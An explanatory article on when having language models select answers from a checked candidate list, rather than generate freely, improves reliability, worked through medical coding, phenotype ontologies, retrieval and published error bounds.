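# Having language models choose from given options instead of generating freely: when it improves reliability, and what it costs

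## Generating an answer and choosing one: the basic distinction

A language model, the kind of program that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. To answer a question, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the answer. This process, called free generation, sets no limit on what the answer may be. The same model can also be used for selection, where its answer must come from a candidate set, a list of acceptable answers that somebody drew up beforehand.

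People usually have a model select from given options to avoid fabrication, meaning answers that refer to things that do not exist, such as a paper nobody wrote or a function missing from a software library. Medical coding shows the difference between generating and selecting more clearly than most tasks, because official lists define which codes exist.

### Why any fluent string can come out

The pieces of text are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, digits, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At each position the network computes one raw score per token, a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring from Logits*, describe ordinary decoding as exactly this step, repeated once for every token of the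 answer. The probability of a whole answer is then a product. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer y,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

A language model computes each token's probability from a power of *e*, which is never zero. Every token therefore has some probability at every position, and so does every string that the vocabulary can spell. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, but this doesn't reliably remove false strings, because a false string can be more probable than a true one. A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and calculating it doesn't include a check against a source of facts. Training raises the probability of strings that resemble the training text, so a well-formed string tends to be relatively probable whether or not it corresponds to anything real.

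### One phrase, three outcomes

Suppose a clinician writes "T2DM with CKD", short for type 2 diabetes with chronic kidney disease, and the billing office needs a code from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. The right code is E11.22. E11 stands for type 2 diabetes, the 2 after the point for kidney complications, and the last digit for the particular complication. Only three codes fall under E11.2: E11.21 (diabetic nephropathy), E11.22 (chronic kidney disease) and E11.29 (other kidney complications).

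In an invented but plausible example, a model writing freely reaches "E11.2" with probability 0.8. For the next digit, it gives 0.6 to 2, 0.2 to 1, 0.1 to 9 and 0.05 to 3. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives 0.48 for E11.22, 0.16 for E11.21, 0.08 for E11.29 and 0.04 for E11.23. E11.23 doesn't exist, but it looks right because the coding system is so regular. In a code table from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare in the United States, a different diabetes family, E08, has the same three kidney endings, 21, 22 and 29. A model that has learned the pattern in one family will often get the next family right, but the pattern doesn't explain the gap between 2 and 9, which is recorded only in the list.

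Now let the model pick from ten codes: the three kidney codes and seven relatives from the reference page *E11 Type 2 diabetes mellitus*, among them E11.65 (with hyperglycemia) and E11.9 (without complications). Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, write selection as a softmax over the M fixed answers instead of over the vocabulary. With a score s for each answer a,

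p(aᵢ | x) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_M))

If each score is the logarithm of the code's probability under free writing, the formula divides that probability by the total for the ten listed codes. Suppose the seven relatives had a combined probability of 0.08. The total is then 0.80, so E11.22 rises from 0.48 to 0.60 and the nine wrong codes together rise from 0.32 to 0.40. The model can no longer choose E11.23, but the odds of right against wrong among the listed codes stay at three to two.

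The model can give a fabricated code, a valid but wrong code, or a correct code. Selecting from a list rules out fabricated codes, provided the list contains only real ones. Selection does not by itself reduce valid but wrong answers, and it can even produce more of them, because some of the probability that would have gone to nonexistent codes goes to real codes that do not fit the patient.

All three occur in practice. In the experiments in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), models got 3 of 25 diagnosis codes right, and some of the wrong codes were correctly formatted but don't exist, such as Z99.999W. Valid but wrong codes are harder to spot. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025) give the example of R26.2 (difficulty walking), which is an error when the record also contains M51.27,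 a displaced spinal disc that fully explains the symptom. In another case, a model mistook an ordinary hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, the long-term blood sugar test, and gave the patient a diabetes code. Most of the near misses they saw were at the last levels of the code hierarchy, where E11.21 and E11.22 differ.

The table below shows how common each outcome was in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models, all since superseded. The models received a set of hospital discharge summaries, with the position of every phrase that needed a code, and generated the codes freely. The codes came from SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary of several hundred thousand concepts with long numeric identifiers. The middle column is calculated from the published figures by subtraction.

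| Model | Fabricated | Valid but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |

Valid but wrong codes outnumber fabricated ones by more than two to one for every model. The split between wrong and correct codes is less certain. The researchers work for a company that sells a coding engine, and they used that engine to annotate much of the test set, so a model that chooses a slightly broader code than the engine does will be counted as wrong. The fabrication figures don't have this problem, because the codes were checked against the March 2025 US release.

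Whether a code exists depends on which list, and which edition of it, is checked. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. Some were right for the phrase, but all of them count as fabricated here because SNOMED CT does not contain them. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) treats M54.50 as a miss for the reference code M54.5, low back pain, though later editions of ICD-10-CM contain M54.50.

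The same work also helps explain why free writing goes wrong. In one experiment, a model could ask unlimited questions of a simulated clinician who had the official descriptions of the correct codes, but a filter removed anything shaped like a code from the replies. On the full list of about 70,000 codes, the model reached an F1 score of only 44 out of 100. F1 falls both when a system gives wrong answers and when it misses right ones. The model did poorly because, even when it knew the condition, it had to turn a description into the exact code from memory. A system that looked the descriptions up in an index did better.

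More training can close much of this gap without any list of options at answer time. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions, and exact matches rose from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, after further training, the figure was 69%. The trained model can still write a code that doesn't exist, such as E11.23.

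Born and colleagues also tested a version in which the model first identified the phrases, a search retrieved the five nearest SNOMED concepts for each, and the model chose one. This almost eliminated fabrication. GPT-5.2 produced no nonexistent codes, and the two Claude models produced one each, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and "foot drop". These errors were possible because the list was only in the prompt, and a model may fail to follow a prompt. Guaranteeing that the model chooses from the list requires a program that rejects any other answer. Accuracy, however, fell sharply. Opus 4.6 found 55% of the correct annotations when it wrote codes freely, but 25% when it chose from five.

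In another experiment, by contrast, choosing worked better than generating. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on assigning codes to 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese, using the International Classification of Primary Care, which has about 1,300 categories. GPT-4o writing codes from memory scored an F1 of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking from search results raised that by 0.27 to 0.31. Most of the improvement came from the search, since taking the first result without a language model scored 0.80 and the best of the 33 models reached 0.87.

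I would not read these two results as a contradiction about selection as such; a likely reason for the gap is the lists.

The two results probably differ because of the lists of codes the models chose from. Born and colleagues searched only official concept names and did not tune the search. De Almeida and colleagues searched an index of 73,563 expressions, including colloquial terms and acronyms, so their lists more often contained the right code. Even with good lists, a model can choose a valid but wrong code. In 49% of the false positives that de Almeida and colleagues categorized, the list contained a right code but the model chose another.

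Sometimes the phrase fits more than one code. In the primary care classification, "chest pain" matches four valid codes, for pain from the heart, the muscles and bones, the airways, or no specified source. Choosing the correct one requires information about the patient, which a shorter list of codes does not provide.

### Three ways to close a task

A classifier scores a fixed set of labels instead of generating text from a vocabulary. Its final layer has one output per label. The network learns from examples whose labels are known, and the label with the highest score becomes the answer. For the diabetes phrase, there is an output for E11.22 but none for E11.23, so the network cannot produce the nonexistent code. It also cannot produce a newly added code until someone extends and retrains it. According to *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice from ACDIS, an association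 of clinical documentation specialists, the edition in force since October 1, 2026 added 190 codes and deleted 30. A classifier from the previous year has no output for any of the 190. Rare labels are also a weakness, because the network sees few examples of them.

Retrieval followed by ranking keeps the full list of codes in a search index outside the model, so adding a code means adding a line to that index. A retriever turns the phrase and every code description into vectors and fetches the closest few. A language model then picks one, or acts as a reranker and reorders them. The 2025 preprint of the primary care study, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, includes a full prompt for "dor coluna" (back pain), with search results containing only three different codes and an instruction to return an empty answer if nothing fits. In *Multimodal Dual-Encoder Retrieval for Automated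 ICD Coding* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each pair of patient and code, and reordering the list by those scores raised a measure of ranking quality over the top eight places from 65% to 71%.

Builders can also reintroduce free generation without much noticing. The system in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* retrieves ten candidates and has a small model pick one, but when even the nearest candidate has a similarity below 0.9, it uses the code the original model generated freely. This may well save some good answers, but it also allows fabricated codes again, and does so on the hardest phrases.

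In constrained decoding, the model still writes token by token, but the program sets the probability of every token that would break a given rule to zero. After "E11.2", for example, the program allows only 1, 2 or 9, and the model chooses among those. The model needs no new layer, and the rule can be a list of allowed answers or something much looser.

### Older than the chatbot

Closed systems, which choose from fixed options, came first. Telephone call routers and early voice assistants used intent classifiers to sort each request into one of a fixed set of purposes, such as checking a balance, and then ran a script for that purpose. Other programs chose their answers from a set of prewritten replies.

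Google's Smart Reply, which offered one-tap answers to email, chose from a set of approved replies even though its model could write freely. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, trained a neural network on email to produce replies token by token. They found that they couldn't show users every probable reply, because real mail contains phrases like "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". So they collected a few million of the most frequent sentences from anonymized mail, built the approved set from these, and made the model choose the best reply in it.

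Scoring every reply for every email would have taken too long, so the engineers arranged the set as a tree in which replies with the same opening share a branch. At each step the program kept only the most promising partial replies that could still become a reply in the set. When it kept 16, it chose the same reply as exhaustive scoring 93% of the time, and when it kept 128, 99% of the time. A separate model decided whether to offer any replies. By 2016 the system was assisting with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox, Google's email app. A year later, as *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes, it still used a fixed set. It found the 100 or so best-scoring replies and typically showed three. If two of those were acceptances, the third was a refusal.

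Smart Reply's list of responses helped more with tone and grammar than with accuracy. For example, "I can do Tuesday" is a well-formed reply, but it is wrong if the user is away that day.

### Where "closed" stops being a useful word

Selection tasks vary in how many options they offer. A yes/no question has two, a multiple-choice question perhaps three to five, the primary care classification about 1,300, and ICD-10-CM more than 94,000, according to Ma and colleagues. Longer lists require a different system design, since five options fit in a prompt and 94,000 do not, but with a list of any size, the model's answer is guaranteed to be an option that somebody put there.

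A grammar, a set of rules for which strings are well formed, is at the far end. The rules of JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, allow infinitely many valid outputs. But the guarantee can fail even when the number of allowed outputs is finite. The rule "a letter, two digits, a point, then four letters or digits" allows about 4.4 billion strings, including the fabricated code Z99.999W. A program enforcing that rule would accept it every time, because the rule describes only the shape of a code, and nobody has checked that each string of that shape stands for a disease.

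The term "closed" is useful only when the allowed answers come from a list whose entries someone could confirm are valid. Otherwise, the constraint ensures only that the output is well formed. A single answer can contain both kinds of output. For example, a JSON record may have a diagnosis field that accepts only listed codes and a comment field that accepts any text, so the model can still cite an unlisted code such as E11.23 in the comment.

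## Deciding whether a task should be closed

Having a model choose from a checked list of answers can help if the model recognizes a right answer more reliably than it produces one, and if the right answer is usually on the list. Even then, the remaining errors may do more damage than the ones this prevents.

### Recognizing an answer and recalling it

Language models, like people, can recognize an answer that they could not have recalled. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up medicine that cures a made-up disease. After each pass through the training sentences, they asked the models for the fact directly and also asked whether a proposed answer was right. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could write the answer themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability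 to write the answer collapsed, while their ability to judge it declined slowly and then leveled off. A plausible reason is that answering yes or no takes one choice among very few tokens, while writing an answer takes a series of choices, any of which can go wrong.

They found the same gap in GPT-5.4, a commercial model that OpenAI has since replaced. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it got half of them right. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If the model judges one true and one false score separately, it accepts only the true one 70% of the time, only the false one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases. Choosing at random in those remaining cases would bring the total to 84% correct.

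The rise from 50% to 84% overstates how much choosing helps the model, because random guessing gets half of all two-way choices right but almost never produces the exact score of a basketball game.

The gap also depends on how much has been written about a fact. The models mostly could neither write nor recognize lottery numbers. They could do both for recent closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, so a list of options would add little. Closing a task should therefore help most with facts that the training text mentions only rarely. Smaller models had a wider gap, though they were also worse at rejecting wrong answers. More reasoning before the answer did not eliminate the gap.

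Exam questions give a second kind of evidence. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' scores on the GPQA-Diamond science test fell by more than 20% when the answer options were removed, even on questions that human reviewers judged to have a single answer. But some of the advantage of having options comes from clues unrelated to the subject, because the wrong options in an exam often differ from the right one in style or length. The researchers trained a small model on the options alone, and it picked the right one 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. A search through a code index returns options similar to the right code, which offer fewer such clues, so an exam score doesn't reliably predict how well a model will choose in a working system.

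*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models imitate writing from the past, comes closer to a fair comparison because its wrong options are answers that models wrote freely. All the reasoning models tested could reject their own wrong answers when shown a right one alongside. Research from 2024 tended to find the opposite, that models produced text better than they understood it. Training for reasoning may explain the difference, or historical imitation may be unusually easy to criticize.

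A list can also help by naming possibilities that the model would not have considered. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026), a model looked for flaws in backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past market data. The test included six examples of each of eight types of flaw. With the eight types listed in the prompt, the model caught all 48 flawed cases. Without the list, it caught 39 when the backtest was described in prose and 35 when it was given as code. Six of the nine cases it missed in prose had the same flaw, which was preparing the data with statistics from the whole period, including data that would not yet have been available at the time of the trades. Every flaw in the test belonged to a listed type, so the result doesn't show how the model would have handled an unlisted one.

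Choosing an answer can be harder than writing one. Chandak and colleagues point out that writing gets easier as the number of right answers grows. For example, it is easy to write down two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be very hard to decide whether two given networks have different structures.

### What the bound on generative errors proves

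There is also a mathematical argument that producing valid answers is harder than judging them, and it is easy to read too much into it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that for any base model, meaning a model that has only been through the first stage of training on a large body of text,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms are as follows.

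- err is the generative error rate, the probability that the model writes an erroneous answer.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on a yes/no test, "Is it valid?". Half of the test items are valid answers, drawn as often as they occur in the training text. The other half are errors, each equally likely. The model counts as saying "valid" when it gives the answer a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V| is the number of valid answers and |E| the number of plausible but erroneous ones.
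- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and add up those probabilities. δ is the difference between that total and the share of the training distribution that the same answers make up.

The proof assumes training text without any errors. Real text contains some, which would push the error rate up.

Take a birthday that the training text never mentions, and leave aside "I don't know" as an answer. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. It is correct about all the wrong dates and mistaken about the right one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then

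2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364

or about 99.7%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

Someone with no knowledge gets half of the yes/no questions wrong and nearly all of the birthdays wrong. The factor of two converts the first error rate to the scale of the second, so it does not mean that writing is twice as hard as judging.

A model that puts all its probability on one wrong date is wrong every time, but δ is 1 and the bound is exactly 0. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate above zero for a model whose confidence is so far from the truth. It does constrain base models, because their training objective pushes δ toward zero. Later training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can move δ away from zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in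 *Nature*, adds that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should not make things up. Fabrication is also not inevitable in a finished system. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates, and *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, makes the same point about models that decline to answer when uncertain.

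The bound also compares the wrong two things for a builder's purpose. It sets writing an answer against judging one answer at a time, and a model that picks from a list does neither. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for picking one of C options when exactly one is right:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the given type can reach on the yes/no test with its best threshold. If no such model can do better than chance, opt is 1/2 and the error rate is at least 1 − 1/C, the same as for blind guessing. With all 365 dates on the list, that minimum is 364/365, no better than writing the date freely. With ten dates it is 90%, because whoever shortened the list and kept the right date on it supplied information about the birthday that the model doesn't have.

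### Coverage times selection accuracy

In a working system, a search or a classifier usually does that cutting, and sometimes it cuts the right answer. The effect on accuracy follows from dividing the cases into two groups. In covered cases the right answer is in the candidate set, and the model picks it with some probability, the selection accuracy. In the other cases, a forced choice (one with no option to decline) is always wrong. So

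accuracy of forced choice = coverage × selection accuracy

*Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for this calculation. The test set had 1,511 short diagnoses in Russian, each needing a three-character ICD-10 code such as J02 or M54. Classifiers trained on 8,552 other diagnoses proposed ten codes for each, which included the right one in 93.05% of cases. Qwen3.5-122B, a model with downloadable weights, then chose one of the ten. It was right in 80.41% of all cases, so its selection accuracy was 80.41 / 93.05, or about 86.4%.

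About 105 diagnoses had no right code on the list, so no model could have chosen correctly. For about 191 more, the right code was on the list, but the model picked another or gave an unusable reply, which the researchers also scored as wrong. Improving the choice could therefore raise accuracy more than improving the list. A complete list with the same selection accuracy would bring overall accuracy to 86.4%, while perfect selection from the same list would bring it to 93.05%.

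The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, write codes without any list, and it got 81.01% right. Closing a task raises accuracy only if coverage × selection accuracy is higher than the accuracy of free generation. Dividing by the selection accuracy gives the break-even coverage:

break-even coverage = accuracy of free generation / selection accuracy = 81.01 / 86.4 ≈ 93.7%

The lists fell short of that by about 0.7 percentage points, or 11 diagnoses. If a model's selection accuracy is lower than its accuracy when writing freely, the break-even coverage is above 100%, so no list can reach it.

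The two approaches differ by nine correct diagnoses out of 1,511, which could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that free generation is more accurate. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because Qwen chose from lists while GPT-5.6-Sol coded freely. GPT-5.6-Sol would have beaten its own free coding if it had picked from the same lists with an accuracy above 87.1%, barely more than Qwen's, but the study reports no such run.

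The best results came from systems that called the language model for only some of the diagnoses.

| Method | Correct codes | Share of cases sent to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate from the classifiers | 74.32% | none |
| Candidates reordered without a language model | 78.56% | none |
| Qwen3.5-122B chooses every time | 80.41% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol writes freely | 81.01% | 100% |
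| Language model chooses only when a gate predicts that it will help | 82.13% | 31.97% |
| Gate combined with the reordered candidates | 83.19% | 31.97% |

The gated system was more accurate than the system that called Qwen every time, with the same ten candidates and a third of the calls. Qwen must therefore have replaced some correct first candidates with wrong ones. The final combination beat free coding by about 33 diagnoses, but much of its advantage over plain selection came from not calling Qwen when the classifiers were probably already right.

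A builder just below the break-even point can lengthen the list. This never reduces coverage, but it adds more wrong options, which can lower selection accuracy. The strongest models can still benefit from a longer list, but weak ones do worse. In the primary care study by de Almeida and colleagues, going from ten search results to a hundred raised GPT-4.5's F1 from 0.856 to 0.874. The F1 of Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, fell from 0.842 to 0.813, and that of a very small version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.51 to 0.13.

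Coverage also varies so much between subjects that a figure from one is of little use in another. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), a model listed plausible products for requests that an online community had already answered. With 40 products per list, the lists included one of the community's recommendations for 95.5% of laptop requests, 76.6% of car requests and 57.1% of headphone requests, though there were only 49 headphone requests. Coverage can be even lower in online shops. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) reports that a combination of search methods found only 30% of the target items among beauty products, even with 3,000 candidates. No model that only reorders those candidates can do better than 30%.

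A model can also choose poorly from a list with high coverage. In *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), models generated large pools of criteria for grading business due-diligence reports. The pools contained 87.6% of the criteria in a reference set, but when a model ranked each pool without seeing that set, its top 60 contained only 34.9% of the reference criteria. Developers can't tell whether to improve the list or the model's selection from it unless they measure both coverage and final accuracy.

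### Which errors cost more

Accuracy counts a fabricated code and a valid but wrong one as equal errors, but their consequences differ. Checking codes against the official list catches only the fabricated ones. When no candidate is right, forced choice always gives a valid but wrong code.

A list of options can also be used to look up freely generated answers, so closing a task should be compared with free generation followed by a lookup. The following hypothetical figures assume 1,000 diagnoses, a penalty of 1 when a clerk has to replace a nonexistent code, and a penalty of 20 when a wrong code enters a patient's record.

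| | Free generation with lookup | Choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 810 | 840 |
| Fabricated, caught by the lookup | 50 | 0 |
| Valid but wrong | 140 | 160 |
| Total errors | 190 | 160 |
| Total cost | 50 × 1 + 140 × 20 = 2,850 | 160 × 20 = 3,200 |

The closed system makes 30 fewer errors but does more harm. In the 50 cases where the first system fabricated a code, the closed system chooses the right code 30 times and a valid but wrong code, which nobody will question, 20 times. With these counts, closing is worse whenever a valid but wrong code is more than two and a half times as harmful as a caught fabrication. Fabrications make up about a quarter of the errors, close to the share Born and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.6.

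Without the lookup, fabricated codes also reach the record. If they also cost 20 each, free generation costs 3,800 and the closed system becomes the better choice. So the case for closing a task is strongest when its output goes unchecked.

Some valid but wrong answers are also more harmful than others. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing a meaning for an acronym is less harmful than making up a capacity limit for an elevator. In medical coding, confusing two kidney complications of diabetes may change a bill slightly, while recording diabetes in someone who doesn't have it can affect their treatment for years. A single penalty of 20 ignores these differences, so a builder with real data should set a separate penalty for each common confusion.

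### What a closed list leaves out

The most obvious loss in a closed task is the ability to handle new items. The classifiers of Kopanichuk and colleagues can assign only the 637 codes in their training data, and the researchers leave unseen codes to future work. They also excluded initial letters with fewer than four examples, including U, V, W and X. U includes the ICD-10 code for COVID-19 (U07.1), and V, W and X cover many kinds of accidents. A hospital that used the system on every case it received would probably see coverage below 93.05%.

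A classifier can miss cases of a rare class even when that class is on the list. In the same study, letters with 250 or fewer examples had lower recall, meaning the classifier found a smaller share of their cases, and it put many of the missed cases under common letters. Overall accuracy can rise even as this happens, because rare cases barely affect it. Disease statistics then undercount rare conditions.

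Lists written by a language model seem more likely to omit acceptable answers than to include wrong ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examined model-written answer keys for questions with several acceptable answers. An automated evaluator attributed 316 key errors to missing answers and 33 to wrong answers that the key accepted. The exact ratio is unreliable, because on a second run the evaluator confirmed only 25% of its own failing verdicts on questions of this kind. Omissions are still plausibly the more common error, because checking a listed answer is easier than noticing a missing one.

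Some answers don't fit in a single field. A clinician may write that a patient has diabetes and kidney disease, and that the kidney disease probably comes from high blood pressure. A human coder could assign several codes, or ask the clinician first. A field that takes one code forces the model to drop part of the answer, along with the word "probably". Letting the model pick up to two codes from a list of ten raises the number of possible answers from 10 to 55, which is manageable. But the model still can't record doubt or conditions unless the builder adds a field for them.

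A closed question can also rest on a false premise. Suppose a form asks which of five drugs caused a patient's rash, but the notes show that the rash began before the patient took any of them. A model that writes freely can point this out. Under forced choice, it has to pick a drug unless the list includes an option like "none of the above", and the person reading the result will not learn that the premise was false. Davidson and colleagues saw a related effect in GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model that refused most requests to write answers on thinly documented topics. When they gave it an answer to judge, it no longer declined in the same way.

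Removing the options from a task also removes information about what kind of answer the builder wants. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of a set of exam questions because they were too vague to answer without their options. In medical coding, a list of five-character codes shows that "diabetes" is not specific enough. A builder who removes the list has to put that information in the instructions.

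### Questions to answer before closing a task

A builder can settle most of this with a few hundred real cases and some questions about the work around the system.

1. **Who keeps the list correct?** Someone has to add new entries and remove withdrawn ones promptly. Davidson and colleagues found that models trained on a changed fact wrote the new answer but went on accepting the old one, so a model may well choose an outdated entry if it is still on the list.

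2. **How often is the right answer on it?** The test cases should be recent and unfiltered, and a person should find the right answer to each before seeing the candidates. With coverage near 93%, a sample of 200 cases leaves a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, and even 1,511 cases leave about 1.3. Neither is precise enough to settle a shortfall of 0.7 points. Rare classes need their own count.

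3. **How well does the same model do without the list?** It should write freely on the same cases, with clear instructions about the form of the answer and a lookup afterward. Otherwise a difference between models can pass for a difference between methods.

4. **Can a case have more than one right answer, or none?** If several answers are equally good, the scoring has to accept all of them. If answers often need a qualification, the list may be more useful as a set of suggestions than as a limit.

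5. **Who would notice a wrong answer that looks right, and how long would it take?** If a specialist reviews every case the same day, a valid but wrong code is a nuisance. If the first person to notice is a doctor reading the record three years later, a few extra fabrications that a program catches at once may be the better bargain.

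## Assembling the candidates: medical terms and bibliographic references

To have a model choose from given options, a developer needs a set of candidates for each case. An ontology, an organized catalog of the concepts in a field, can have tens of thousands of terms, and a bibliography can have millions of papers. A program therefore has to search the full collection and give the model a short list.

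### From a collection to a numbered list

Geneticists record patients' signs and symptoms using the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which gives each term an identifier, such as HP:0001337 for tremor. Suppose a researcher needs the identifier for "bilateral foot drop", an inability to lift the front of either foot.

The builder first chooses an authoritative collection, here the official HPO release. A program then builds an index, a searchable copy of the collection that includes each term's synonyms. When the phrase comes in, the retriever finds the k entries closest to it, where the builder sets k. The program numbers these entries and shows them to the model, preferably with a description of each, because names alone can be hard to tell apart. The model replies with a number, and the program copies the identifier from the matching record.

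Having the program copy the identifiers removes one source of error. A model can pick the right term and still mistype its identifier, and Born and colleagues saw two fabricated codes even when the models had a list in the prompt. If the model must reply with a number from 1 to 20, the program can reject any other reply, and the identifier always matches the chosen term.

Many retrievers find the closest entries with embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how similar the directions of two vectors a and b are:

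cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The program computes the vectors for the whole collection in advance, so it only has to compute one more for each new phrase.

In *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) built an index of this kind for the HPO. They used BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, to produce a vector for each token in a phrase, then averaged the vectors. Adding synonyms expanded their list of 17,957 terms to 30,234 entries.

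The closest entry is sometimes the wrong one. For "bilateral foot drop", the top result was "bilateral clubfoot", a deformity present at birth, with a similarity of 0.94, while "foot drop" scored 0.93. For "pale fundi", which describes the back of the eye, "pale eyelashes" scored 0.92 and "depigmented fundus" scored 0.91. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, was given the 20 closest entries, it chose the better term both times. So a retriever can be useful without ranking the right answer first, as long as it includes that answer in the list.

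### How many candidates to show

When each case has one right answer, recall at k is the share of cases in which that answer is among the first k results, which is the same as the coverage of a list of length k. If a case has several right answers, recall at k is the share of them found in the first k results, averaged over cases.

The extra entries on a longer list are easy to mistake for the right one, because the search picked them for their resemblance to the phrase. If going from 10 candidates to 40 raises recall from 90% to 95% but lowers selection accuracy from 94% to 88%, overall accuracy, the product of the two, drops from 84.6% to 83.6%, and the longer prompts also cost more.

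Hier and colleagues tried lists of 1 to 50 entries with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Accuracy rose until the list reached 20 entries and then stayed level. Either the search had stopped finding new right answers by then, or it was still finding them and the extra distractors were causing as many new errors. Recall at each list length would have shown which, but they didn't publish it. If the search had stopped finding right answers, a longer list is useless and the builder needs a better search. If the distractors were causing the errors, a stronger model might benefit from the longer list.

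### Matching medical terms

Models are bad at recalling HPO identifiers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gets only about 8% right, according to *From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026). The identifiers are arbitrary numbers, so knowing what a tremor is doesn't help a model produce 0001337. The model must have learned which number goes with which term, but 40% to 50% of the identifiers in the HPO and the Gene Ontology, a similar catalog of what genes do, never appear as annotations in the biomedical literature.

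Further training doesn't fully solve this. Hou and colleagues taught models to reproduce nearly all the ICD codes in their training pairs, but Pericharla and colleagues also tested held-back pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 600 pairs at a time. It improved little on the held-back HPO and Gene Ontology identifiers and lost some it had known before. It improved more on unseen gene symbols such as TP53 (tumor protein p53), probably because those symbols resemble the names. When an identifier is an arbitrary number, each pair has to be learned separately or looked up.

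Hier and colleagues tested the lookup on 1,820 signs and symptoms from descriptions of 236 neurogenetic diseases. They asked models for the best HPO term and its identifier, once without help and once with the 20 closest entries in the prompt. They counted an answer as correct if the term meant the same as the original phrase and the identifier was right.

| Model | Writing freely | Choosing from 20 |
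|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 85% |

Taking the closest entry from the search, with no language model involved in the choice, gave 69%. This was higher than either model scored when writing from memory. Having a model choose added another 16 to 19 percentage points.

The tests used different terms, which may explain the gap between GPT-4o's 62% and the 8% above. Pericharla and colleagues sample identifiers evenly from the most used to the least used, while descriptions of neurological diseases probably mention common signs more often.

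When the models made errors writing freely, they usually gave the right term, or nearly the right one, with the wrong identifier. A program could have repaired many of those answers by discarding the identifier and looking up the term. Hier and colleagues didn't test that, so some of the improvement may come from giving the models the identifiers rather than from having them choose among terms.

With the list, GPT-4o's wrong answers fell from about a third of the terms to about 12%, calculated from the published precision and recall. In both conditions it gave no answer for another 3% or 4%. It isn't clear how many of the remaining errors come from the search. If GPT-3.5 Turbo always answered from the list, its 88% means that at least 88% of the lists contained a right term. GPT-4o's selection accuracy would then be between 85% and 97%, and that range is too wide for a builder to know whether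 to fix the search or the selection.

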